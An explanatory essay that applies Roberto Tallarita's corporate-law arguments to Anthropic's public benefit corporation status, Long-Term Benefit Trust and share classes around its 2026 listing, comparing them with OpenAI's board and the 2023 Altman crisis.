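# Roberto Tallarita on Anthropic's public benefit corporation status and Long-Term Benefit Trust

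## Tallarita and the company structure he assesses

Roberto Tallarita is a corporate law scholar at Harvard whose research includes how AI companies govern themselves. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models and went public in November 2026. It has promised since its founding to put humanity's benefit first, and it has adopted unusual legal arrangements to support that promise.

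Tallarita asks whether a company can bind itself to safety when safety costs money. His answer in December 2023, after a boardroom crisis at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was mostly no. He expects the profit motive to overcome any legal structure when enough money is at stake, and he thinks even a good structure can help only until governments take over the control of catastrophic risk. Others have since raised the same question about Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

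Tallarita, now an assistant professor, spent more than a decade working on cross-border corporate deals, as an associate at Kirkland & Ellis in New York and as a partner at an Italian firm, according to Harvard Law School's faculty profile, *Roberto Tallarita*. With Lucian Bebchuk he wrote "The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance" (2020), about the view that company leaders should weigh the interests of workers, customers and society as well as those of shareholders. *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, cites that paper in a discussion of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He has also studied unequal voting rights among shareholders, and his "Hohfeld in the Boardroom", named after the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, is forthcoming.

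His fullest statement on AI companies is "AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance", which the Harvard Business Review published on 5 December 2023. It makes a complete argument, but its case is OpenAI, whose board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before and then failed to keep him out. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in June 2024, explained its reasoning that investors with no formal say in a company can still hire away its people, and that a company that truly gave up profit would struggle to raise money against rivals that stayed vague about it. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) lists the article's five lessons, one of which is that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives".

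Tallarita discusses Anthropic in a podcast interview of 10 November 2026. The written introduction by Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, lists the topics (the company's legal form, its trust, its share classes, and what would make a safety commitment last) but gives none of Tallarita's conclusions. It also cites a recent article in which Tallarita sets out some thoughts on what could come next for Anthropic. He develops his reasoning in the 2023 article and the academic papers. Any conclusions about Anthropic drawn from those works are applications of his ideas that he may or may not endorse.

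### Shares, votes and directors

A company raises money by selling shares. A share normally carries a claim on the profits and a vote at shareholder meetings. Shareholders do not run the business. They elect a board of directors, the board chooses and supervises the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else. The charter is the founding document, which sets out what the company is for, what classes of shares exist and what the holders of each class may vote on. (In Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic and of most large American companies, its formal name is the certificate of incorporation.)

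Companies usually give each share one vote, so whoever buys more than half of the shares can choose the board, and through it the chief executive. Anthropic's September 2023 account of its governance starts from this point. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often also pay directors in stock, so every mechanism of accountability pushes a board towards the shareholders' financial interests. A director who held back a profitable product for the public's sake would have to answer to the shareholders who lost money from the delay.

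Founders have long been able to avoid this with a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. A founder whose shares have ten votes each can sell most of the company and still control it. This protects the founder from the shareholders but doesn't make the founder accountable to anyone else.

### The charter and the trust

Anthropic's founders first organised it as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The company did not think this was enough, observing in its 2023 account that the PBC form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

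Anthropic's remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2021, it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan and redesign it. It then amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the terms as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. It would reach a majority within four years at the latest. When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it also gave its newer investors a board seat.

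The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust". Its trustees manage it for a stated aim, which is the same as Anthropic's, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. The trustees get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask the company for information, though it may refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential information. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

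Anthropic justifies this structure by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over price and terms. Anthropic expects AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale, from national security to the disruption of whole economies, before law and custom catch up. It therefore wanted some directors to be chosen by people with no financial stake in the company. For example, it says the trust could ensure that the company's leaders have reason to test new models carefully for catastrophic risk and do not put being first to market above everything else.

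Anthropic never presented this structure as a sacrifice of profit. Morley and colleagues report that the founders believed safety and commercial success go together, since a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic also said it did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. Tallarita took a fairly similar view in 2023, when he wrote that the best hope for private governance of AI safety was "to strike an alliance with the profit motive". He and the company differ over cases where safety and profit conflict, which Anthropic built the trust to handle. Anthropic was cautious about how well the trust would work in those cases, calling it an experiment and declining to recommend it to others.

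### The board and the trustees in October 2026

The board had grown to seven seats by the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), uses the charter then in force to set out who elected each director as of 7 October. Holders of common stock elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock, the kind that backers of a private company usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats. It had filled three, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth was vacant.

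According to *The 2tn moral machine*, a Substack essay, the trust's appointees had held a majority of the board seats since April 2026, well within the four-year limit. But in early October, with that seat vacant, they were only three of six directors, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie. Presumably the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but its right to elect a majority is worth less while its appointees don't make up one.

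The trustees serve one-year terms and hold no equity in Anthropic. The company's board picked the original five after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Since then the sitting trustees alone have chosen new ones, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, whom the trust is supposed to check, and consider their views.

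Shah was still chair in late October 2026. The newer trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background Anthropic gives as law, governance and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July. The latest is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported on 21 October.

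The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointments partly support this. How much it matters depends on what one wants the trustees to do. People who have run large institutions may be better at choosing directors who will stand up to shareholders, but worse at telling when a technical warning is serious. Tallarita's 2023 article partly defends outsiders. He argued that AI companies need directors with "cognitive distance" from the developers, who see the risks differently, and he suspected that the OpenAI board that fired Altman had too many AI experts on it. However, he was writing about board members, not the trustees who choose them.

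### The share classes and the stock market listing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

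| Class | Who holds it | Vote on directors | Vote on other shareholder matters | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One vote per share, for directors outside the trust's seats | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None in general | No |
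| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the vote for directors outside the trust's seats | 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | Certain limited matters only | No |

The main novelty was the single Class F share, whose number of votes changes with the number held by Class A shareholders. Founders' high-vote shares at most technology companies carry a fixed number of votes, so founders lose voting power as they sell or as the company issues new stock. If the Class A shareholders have 499 million votes, the Class F share carries 501 million; if the company doubles the Class A stock, it carries 1,002 million. Public investors can never outvote it, even if they all vote together. They also do not appear to keep a reserved seat like the one Razavi held, because the general vote now covers every director whom the trust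 does not elect.

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase from the filing that appears in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of 27 October. This argument rests on confidence in particular insiders, whereas in 2023 Anthropic argued for the trust on the grounds that directors should answer to somebody outside the company with no financial stake in it. Tallarita's lesson is that a structure has to constrain both investors and executives. The Class F share constrains only the investors, so the trust has to constrain the executives.

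The founders' vote may not last forever. When most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share has gone with them, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could not replace all the directors in a single year. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and may skip some of the usual requirements. It has used that freedom to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent of management. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which in late October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust.

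Trading began on 19 November 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, compared the founders' 50.1% with the trust's board majority and asked who could refuse if safety and profit conflicted. Going by the charter, it should be the trust, because the board supervises the chief executive and the trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz, after a close reading of the filing, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, since together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge only once enough of them have left.

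## What public benefit corporation status requires and what it leaves to goodwill

Anthropic's directors have the legal duties that Delaware gives to directors of public benefit corporations, whoever controls the board. Eight short sections of the state's corporate law set out these duties. Tallarita tests a duty like this by asking who could sue the directors for breaking it.

### What the statute requires

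Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company subject to ordinary corporate law except where the subchapter changes it (§ 361). Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people other than the stockholders, including artistic and technological effects (§ 362).

The main rule is the balancing duty in § 365(a), under which the board "shall manage or direct" the company in a way that balances the three sets of interests. The word "shall" makes balancing mandatory, but the statute doesn't specify how much profit a board should give up for how much public benefit, so a board that gives the public's interests little weight has not obviously failed to balance.

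The next subsection, § 365(b), removes much of this obligation. Directors owe no duty to anyone because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is to humanity, so the people it names as beneficiaries cannot use this part of the law to hold its directors to that purpose. Directors also face a very low standard in their duties to stockholders and the company. They meet it if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

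Directors also have some protection if they fail to meet that standard. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let companies waive directors' liability for money damages and cover their legal costs, unless the charter provides otherwise (§ 365(c)). A director who lost such a case would therefore often pay nothing, though a court could still order the company to change course.

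At least every two years, a PBC must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted its public benefit (§ 366). The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outside body certify it unless its charter or bylaws require this. A company that wants to stop being a PBC follows the ordinary rules for changing a charter, which require a board resolution and a stockholder vote unless the charter demands more.

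### Who can sue

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty (§ 367). If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Going public made the duty easier to enforce in one respect. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. At that price, 2% of the company is worth about $35 billion, while a $2 million stake is roughly a ten-thousandth of one percent. Only very large investors could have brought a case before the listing, but now a moderately wealthy charity could, or a group of individuals pooling their shares.

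However, the duty also covers the stockholders' financial interests. A hedge fund with $2 million in shares could equally complain that the directors had favoured the public too much, and it would have a more obvious motive to do so.

### Tallarita's argument

*Hohfeld in the Boardroom* (Tallarita, 2026) starts from the idea that a duty exists only where somebody holds the matching right. In Hohfeld's theory, a legal relation always connects two people with respect to one activity. If B has a duty to pay A $100 by Tuesday, A has a right to be paid by then. A privilege means only that nobody has a right to stop the holder from doing something. It gives no reason to expect that the holder will do it.

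Tallarita uses the example of a company choosing between a cheap, polluting plant and a more expensive, greener one. Saying that the company's purpose should include the environment does little to settle what the law requires of the manager. The manager might owe shareholders a duty not to build the greener plant at their expense, might be free to choose, or might be obliged to build the greener plant. If the manager is obliged to build it, someone must have the right to insist on it, whether shareholders, the state or the people who would breathe the pollution. These arrangements differ a great deal in practice, and talk of "purpose" makes it unclear which one a reformer has in mind.

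He also borrows a cynical test from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn: "absence of remedy is absence of right". By this test, a duty that no court will enforce amounts to no duty. Tallarita applies it to shareholders as well as to the public. Courts defer to the board's judgment on nearly everything, although lawyers often say that directors must maximise shareholder value. Courts enforce that duty mainly when a board decides to sell the company for cash, or when its leaders blatantly harm shareholders, as Henry Ford did when he framed a decision as a choice between paying shareholders and helping workers. Managers of ordinary companies therefore already have a wide privilege to favour the public.

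His second premise is that many proposals for stakeholder governance create no enforceable right and leave this privilege as wide as before, or wider. He examines three of them:

- The shareholder activist James McRitchie sued Meta's directors, arguing that they owed diversified shareholders a duty not to harm the wider economy. This looks like a real duty, but a court would have had to decide whether Meta's actions harmed the economy as a whole, and the judge dismissed the case.
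- The World Economic Forum's "New Paradigm" of 2016 asked boards for high ethical standards and long-term thinking, in terms too vague for anyone to enforce.
- The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales propose assemblies of investors to advise companies on moral questions. Unless the advice is binding, managers can ignore it.

McRitchie's case seems the most relevant to PBCs, because a duty to balance everybody's interests is about as general as a duty not to harm the economy. Tallarita thinks a general duty to serve society would be unworkable for the same reason a general duty to maximise profit is. Managers face countless options, and a court has no reliable way to pick the best one.

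Another problem with relying on privilege is that shareholders have no duty to put up with a decision that costs them money. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. If they hold on to the dish, they don't violate any right of his. Similarly, managers may spend shareholders' money on the public, but the shareholders can fire the directors.

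If shareholders do leave the managers alone, the outcome depends on what the managers want. The third premise is therefore that a wider privilege helps society only if the people who hold it are benevolent. Tallarita thinks disagreement about managers' benevolence underlies the classic debate of 1931–32 between the law professors Merrick Dodd and Adolf Berle. Dodd expected managers to develop a sense of social responsibility and wanted to give them more freedom. Berle saw no sign of such responsibility and no mechanism to enforce it. Tallarita thinks the evidence for benevolence is no better today.

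He concludes that a reformer should widen managers' privilege only where there is persuasive evidence that the managers are benevolent, and otherwise pair it with enforceable duties or countervailing powers. In an interview with Siegenthaler (2026) in *Faculty Features*, he said more bluntly that a reformer who lacks such evidence and wants a particular outcome should "go the old-fashioned way and simply impose duties", and give the matching rights to people who can hold managers to account.

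I think the weakest step is treating an unenforceable duty as no duty at all.

People obey rules for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit, and Tallarita accepts that conscience and social pressure can move managers. Berle complained that corporate lawyers did not advise their clients in terms of social responsibility. A PBC's lawyers have to give such advice, because the statute requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. That advice may change what directors discuss even if nobody sues, although it's hard to know by how much.

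### Where he places the PBC

In a footnote to the plant example, Tallarita does not treat the PBC statute as pure privilege. He writes that it could be read to give shareholders a strict right that directors choose the option that favours the public whenever the alternative would be "a clearly unbalanced decision". He adds that only shareholders may sue. On this reading, the duty is real but narrow, and the shareholders who can enforce it would usually gain from its breach.

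The footnote is about PBCs in general. Tallarita discussed Anthropic's own PBC status in the November 2026 interview, but Frazier's introduction doesn't include Tallarita's opinion of it.

### What directors have reason to do

In "The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance" (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the premise that corporate leaders will be benevolent, asking what incentive they have to favour stakeholders when it costs shareholders money. They argued that giving leaders more power in the hope that they would use it well would be bad for both shareholders and stakeholders, and that laws and regulations would protect stakeholders more effectively.

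Some of the best evidence for this comes from a separate study they published with Kobi Kastiel in 2021. Some American states explicitly allow directors to consider workers, communities and other stakeholders when they sell a company. If directors were inclined to help these groups, the sale contracts should include protections for them. Tallarita reports that corporate leaders generally did not use their discretion to bargain for any. He concedes that shareholders' and stakeholders' interests may have coincided in these deals, or that stakeholders may have benefited in some other way, but he doubts that this explains why protections were almost entirely absent.

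The study is good evidence that merely permitting directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of others achieves little at ordinary companies. It's weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose founders chose the PBC form voluntarily. The PBC statute also requires this balancing, which the states in the study only allowed, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, whereas shareholders elected the boards in the study.

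Tallarita and his co-authors have also suggested that corporate promises of social responsibility could reduce public support for regulation by reassuring voters that companies will deal with the problem themselves. This would matter a lot for AI, because he thinks governments must eventually take over control of catastrophic risk. But he reports that Kim, Macey and Underhill tested the idea in 2025 and found no economically significant effect in either direction.

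### If the board released an unsafe model

The following case, which is not from Tallarita's article, applies his theory to Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars. Its safety staff tell the board that the model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The directors believe them but release the model anyway.

A member of the public who feared such an attack could not sue under the PBC statute, because the directors owe them no duty under it. Someone the model injured might have a claim under other laws, such as those on negligence or dangerous products, and a regulator might be able to act if a safety law applied. But those laws would apply equally if Anthropic were an ordinary company.

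A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue the board for failing to balance the required interests, but would first have to find out what the directors believed. The directors knew about the danger, so it would be hard to argue that their decision was uninformed. Owning Anthropic stock would not normally be enough to show that they had a conflict of interest. The shareholder would have to argue instead that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the release.

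Whether the shareholder's suit succeeded would depend heavily on the board's stated reasons. If the minutes recorded that the directors expected deaths and thought the revenue was worth it, the shareholder might well win, because the directors would have openly sacrificed the public to the shareholders, the reverse of Ford's case. A court would probably defer to the directors if the minutes instead recorded their belief that a competitor would soon release something equally dangerous, and that Anthropic needed the revenue to stay at the frontier and influence how the industry handles safety. The directors would not have to invent this argument, since Morley and colleagues attribute much the same belief to the founders.

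If the board held the model back and a profit-minded shareholder sued, that case would probably fail too, because a reasonable person could approve of the delay. In Hohfeld's terms, the directors have a broad privilege limited by a narrow duty. They may release the model or withhold it, and the law will protect them either way unless their reasons are outrageous.

The trust probably could not meet the 2% or $2 million threshold for bringing the suit itself, because its Class T shares are few and carry at most a very small financial claim. It would have to use its power to remove directors instead.

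### The case for the form

Anthropic's defenders can reply that nobody meant PBC status to safeguard the company's mission by itself. Morley and colleagues describe it as allowing the board to pursue the mission alongside profit, and the trust as a supplement. PBC status protects directors who want to be careful, and the trust is supposed to ensure that the company has such directors.

The protection is useful, though less than it first appears. Directors of an ordinary company can usually delay a product by arguing that caution is good for shareholders in the long run, but they cannot safely admit that the delay will cost shareholders money and that they are doing it for the public. A PBC's directors can write that in their minutes, and a board that can discuss a danger honestly may make better decisions about it. They also have a legal basis for weighing the public's interests against the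 highest cash bid if they sell the company. But this helps only directors who already want to put safety first, and Tallarita's objection concerns directors who do not.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's leaders are willing to act for the public benefit. Dario Amodei said at the listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit has been built into Anthropic's DNA", NPR reported. He told CNBC the same day that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing something more like 90, and spending the rest of its capacity on building the model properly. Huamani also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Neither man's statements are the kind of verifiable evidence that Tallarita's rule requires. The company's good intentions will also come under more pressure now. It is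 expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

The trust satisfies Tallarita's rule better than public benefit corporation status does, because the rule accepts countervailing powers as an alternative to enforceable duties. He mentions the power to appoint or remove directors, which the trust has, as one way to shape a company's decisions indirectly. The trust also deals with part of the shrimp-salad problem, because shareholders cannot vote out the directors it elects, though they can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. By his criteria, Anthropic's structure is considerably more serious than the three proposals he criticises.

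But the trustees also have discretion over whether to remove a director who votes for an unsafe release. They own no shares in Anthropic, which takes away one bad reason for doing nothing but doesn't give them a strong reason to confront a successful company. As of 2023, the trust's terms did allow the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough, to go to court to enforce the trust.

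## Anthropic's trust compared with OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had more legal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trustees have over Anthropic. In November 2023 the board used that power to fire CEO Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days. Tallarita discusses why the board failed in his Harvard Business Review article.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, when OpenAI needed more capital, it set up for-profit subsidiaries, sold equity in them to investors and moved its employees into them. The nonprofit's board still oversaw everything. Its directors had no duty to make money for anyone, and investors accepted a profit cap of up to 100 times their investment.

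On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) reports that about 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The board's motives for firing Altman are still disputed. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review instead attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, and Fortune (2026) reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a board can choose safety over profit. It is more useful for judging whether a board that owes investors nothing can carry out a decision that investors and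 staff expect to cost them a lot of money.

### The five lessons

Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from the crisis. Board Agenda gives the lessons in order, and Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review supplies much of the reasoning:

1. A company that is serious about its social purpose cannot rely on traditional corporate governance. It has to limit the power of investors and executives alike. OpenAI had gone unusually far by raising money for a business that a nonprofit fully controlled.
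2. Even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita allowed that a watertight design might be possible, but "no corporate planner has come up with one". He suspected that OpenAI's planners had no real incentive to try, given the size of the investments.
3. Making directors independent of investors and executives is not enough. They also need encouragement to pursue the social goal, perhaps through outside scrutiny of their decisions or incentives designed around that goal.
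4. Making safety profitable is more promising than trying to curb greed and ambition. Tallarita was not sure that private governance of AI safety was achievable at all.
5. AI companies should make the composition of their boards a top priority. Besides having "cognitive distance" from the developers, directors should put in the time and argue openly. Tallarita thought that the board that replaced the one that fired Altman, with more mainstream business people, might also have too little distance.

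The lessons come from OpenAI, so their implications for Anthropic are inferred. The third poses the most difficulty for Anthropic's trust. Anthropic has taken great care to remove a motive to favour profit by making the trustees financially disinterested, but it has done less to give them a reason to favour safety, beyond their own convictions and the terms of the trust.

### Legal power and the power to make a decision last

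The board's legal right to dismiss Altman remained intact, but Microsoft, which had no formal say in OpenAI, could offer jobs to him and everyone who wanted to follow him. Tallarita compared this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Much of an AI company's value is in what its staff know and can do, and a charter doesn't oblige them to stay. If the directors had stood by the dismissal, they might have kept control of an organisation with almost no staff.

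A board needs the legal power to make a decision, which comes from statutes, charters and share classes. For the decision to last, it also needs enough support from the people and suppliers the company depends on, which a charter can't guarantee.

Investors can leave as easily as employees, so Tallarita expected a company that truly gave up profit to lose investors to rivals with vaguer commitments.

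Investors in Anthropic's record stock offering bought shares in a company whose board majority they cannot elect. This shows that investors will tolerate a lot of control on behalf of a mission when the business is growing fast enough. The offering is weaker evidence against Tallarita's prediction than it seems, because Anthropic has never promised to give up profit. It is closer to the ambiguous company he expected to do well than to the one he expected to run short of capital.

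### Amoral drift

In his second lesson, Tallarita borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a high price, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. Many shareholders would rather it stayed clean, but they sell because each holds too few shares to affect the outcome and doesn't feel responsible for it. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and make the company dirtier themselves. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without any bidder.

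Anthropic has good defences against this version of the problem. Hart and Zingales suggest unequal voting shares and entrenched, foundation-style boards as protection, and Anthropic has the Class F share and the trust. Even someone who bought every Class A share could not take over the board while the founders' vote lasts.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have defended themselves against the wrong people. It is concerned with "superstakeholders", employees and technology suppliers who also hold large equity stakes. Salaried employees usually prefer a stable company to a risky one, but equity gives them a shareholder's appetite for risk. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving. An employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Outside investors had considered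 valuing that equity at zero after Altman's dismissal. Microsoft's leverage came from the servers OpenAI ran on. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them.

The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, but its theory fits the known facts better than the original model does, since there was no takeover bid and no shareholder vote. The theory also fits Tallarita's point about hiring and explains why so many people were willing to be hired.

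If the chapter is right, the remedy has to change how employees are paid. One option is to grant staff more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it has accidents. Safety is hard to measure, though, so whoever measures it would have a lot of influence over pay. According to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge. Timing is harder to fix, because such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some hazards may take much longer to appear.

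A company could also pay staff and suppliers in cash, raised through debt that penalises it for abandoning its mission. For example, lenders might accept low interest on a bond that converts into equity if the founders give up on safety. The main concern raised in the chapter is that private startups would find few buyers for such bonds. A listed company can at least offer them to the public.

### The two designs

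Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for the people in both companies who can override investors for the sake of the mission. The table compares the guardians' position at Anthropic with that at OpenAI before and after its October 2025 restructuring.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardians | Directors of the nonprofit | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | Trustees |
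| Who chooses them | Sitting directors | Sitting directors | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
| What they control | The whole organisation | All seats on the company's board, major transactions, and safety decisions | Four of the seven board seats |
| Financial stake | No incentives that align them with investors | The foundation owns 26% of the company | No equity |
| Who can hold them to account | Other directors and the state attorney general | Other directors and the state attorney general | The company and large, long-term stockholders |

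The biggest difference from OpenAI in 2023 is that Anthropic's trustees don't run the company. OpenAI's nonprofit directors could dismiss Altman themselves. If Anthropic's trustees wanted to stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. Kevin Frazier, the law school programme director who interviewed Tallarita, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves such decisions to the board.

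The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors misjudged the mood of the staff because they were so far from daily operations. Anthropic's board includes its chief executive and president, who ought to know what the staff would accept. But the other directors might one day have to overrule those two, so distance from the business may also have an advantage.

The chapter reviews research on companies owned by foundations, which has mixed implications for how close guardians should be to the company they oversee. These companies keep to their missions better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. They also do better when those directors think of themselves as something like owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees probably won't, because they serve one-year terms and two of the original five had already left. The short terms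 may matter less than the chapter suggests, since Neil Buddy Shah has been a trustee from the start and is now chair.

The trust is weaker on accountability. OpenAI's nonprofit at least answered to a public official, whereas only Anthropic and its stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Tallarita recognizes that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

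Tallarita's November 2026 interview covered the disinterested trustees, but Frazier's introduction does not give Tallarita's opinion of them. Frazier himself told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Tallarita raises a similar concern in his third lesson, where he says directors need something besides good character to keep them on course.

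### Whether it could happen at Anthropic

During the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel told TIME in 2024 that he had said it could not. One reason was that directors elected by Anthropic's trust, unlike those of OpenAI's nonprofit, still owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not take such drastic action.

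This legal argument is weaker than it sounds, because the balancing duty leaves directors so much freedom. If four directors elected by the trust concluded that the chief executive was endangering the public, they could dismiss him and would have a respectable defence in court. The founders' 50.1% vote would not help him directly, because it doesn't cover those four seats.

Fried and Reiter have a better argument for Israel's conclusion. They agree that a collapse like OpenAI's is much less likely at Anthropic, mainly because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust, and they expect this threat to deter the trustees from going too far. They disagree with Tallarita about the events of 2023, in which he saw a board too weak to resist the profit motive. In their view, the board nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe, since several of its most safety-minded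 researchers eventually left to start competitors.

Both readings can be true, but they point to opposite remedies. Giving investors more power over the guardians makes both reckless and justified dismissals less likely. Israel's answer can reassure an Anthropic investor, but it should worry anyone counting on the trust to stop a dangerous release, because it means the trust is less likely to challenge the company and gives no reason to think a challenge would succeed.

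Israel also told TIME that Amazon and Google, which together had then invested some $6 billion in Anthropic, held no voting shares and so could not force a change to the trust. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, but it had influence because OpenAI needed its money and computers. Dario Amodei emphasised that Amazon's and Google's investments were far smaller than Microsoft's deal, which entitled it to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered $13 billion. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, worried about what Anthropic's board would do if the company ran short of money and had to consider asking a large technology company for more. Anthropic's stock offering has since made it less dependent on any one backer, though not on investors in general.

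Tallarita overlooks that the ability of staff to leave can favor safety as well as profit. He treats it as favoring profit because it did at OpenAI in 2023. But all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined Anthropic within weeks. If Anthropic's directors blocked a release and most of the researchers agreed with them, a threat of mass resignation would strengthen the board. The staff's convictions might therefore matter more than the trust's legal terms. However, Anthropic's employees have also had valuable equity, and nobody knows how they would weigh it against their fears about a particular model.

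### OpenAI after its restructuring

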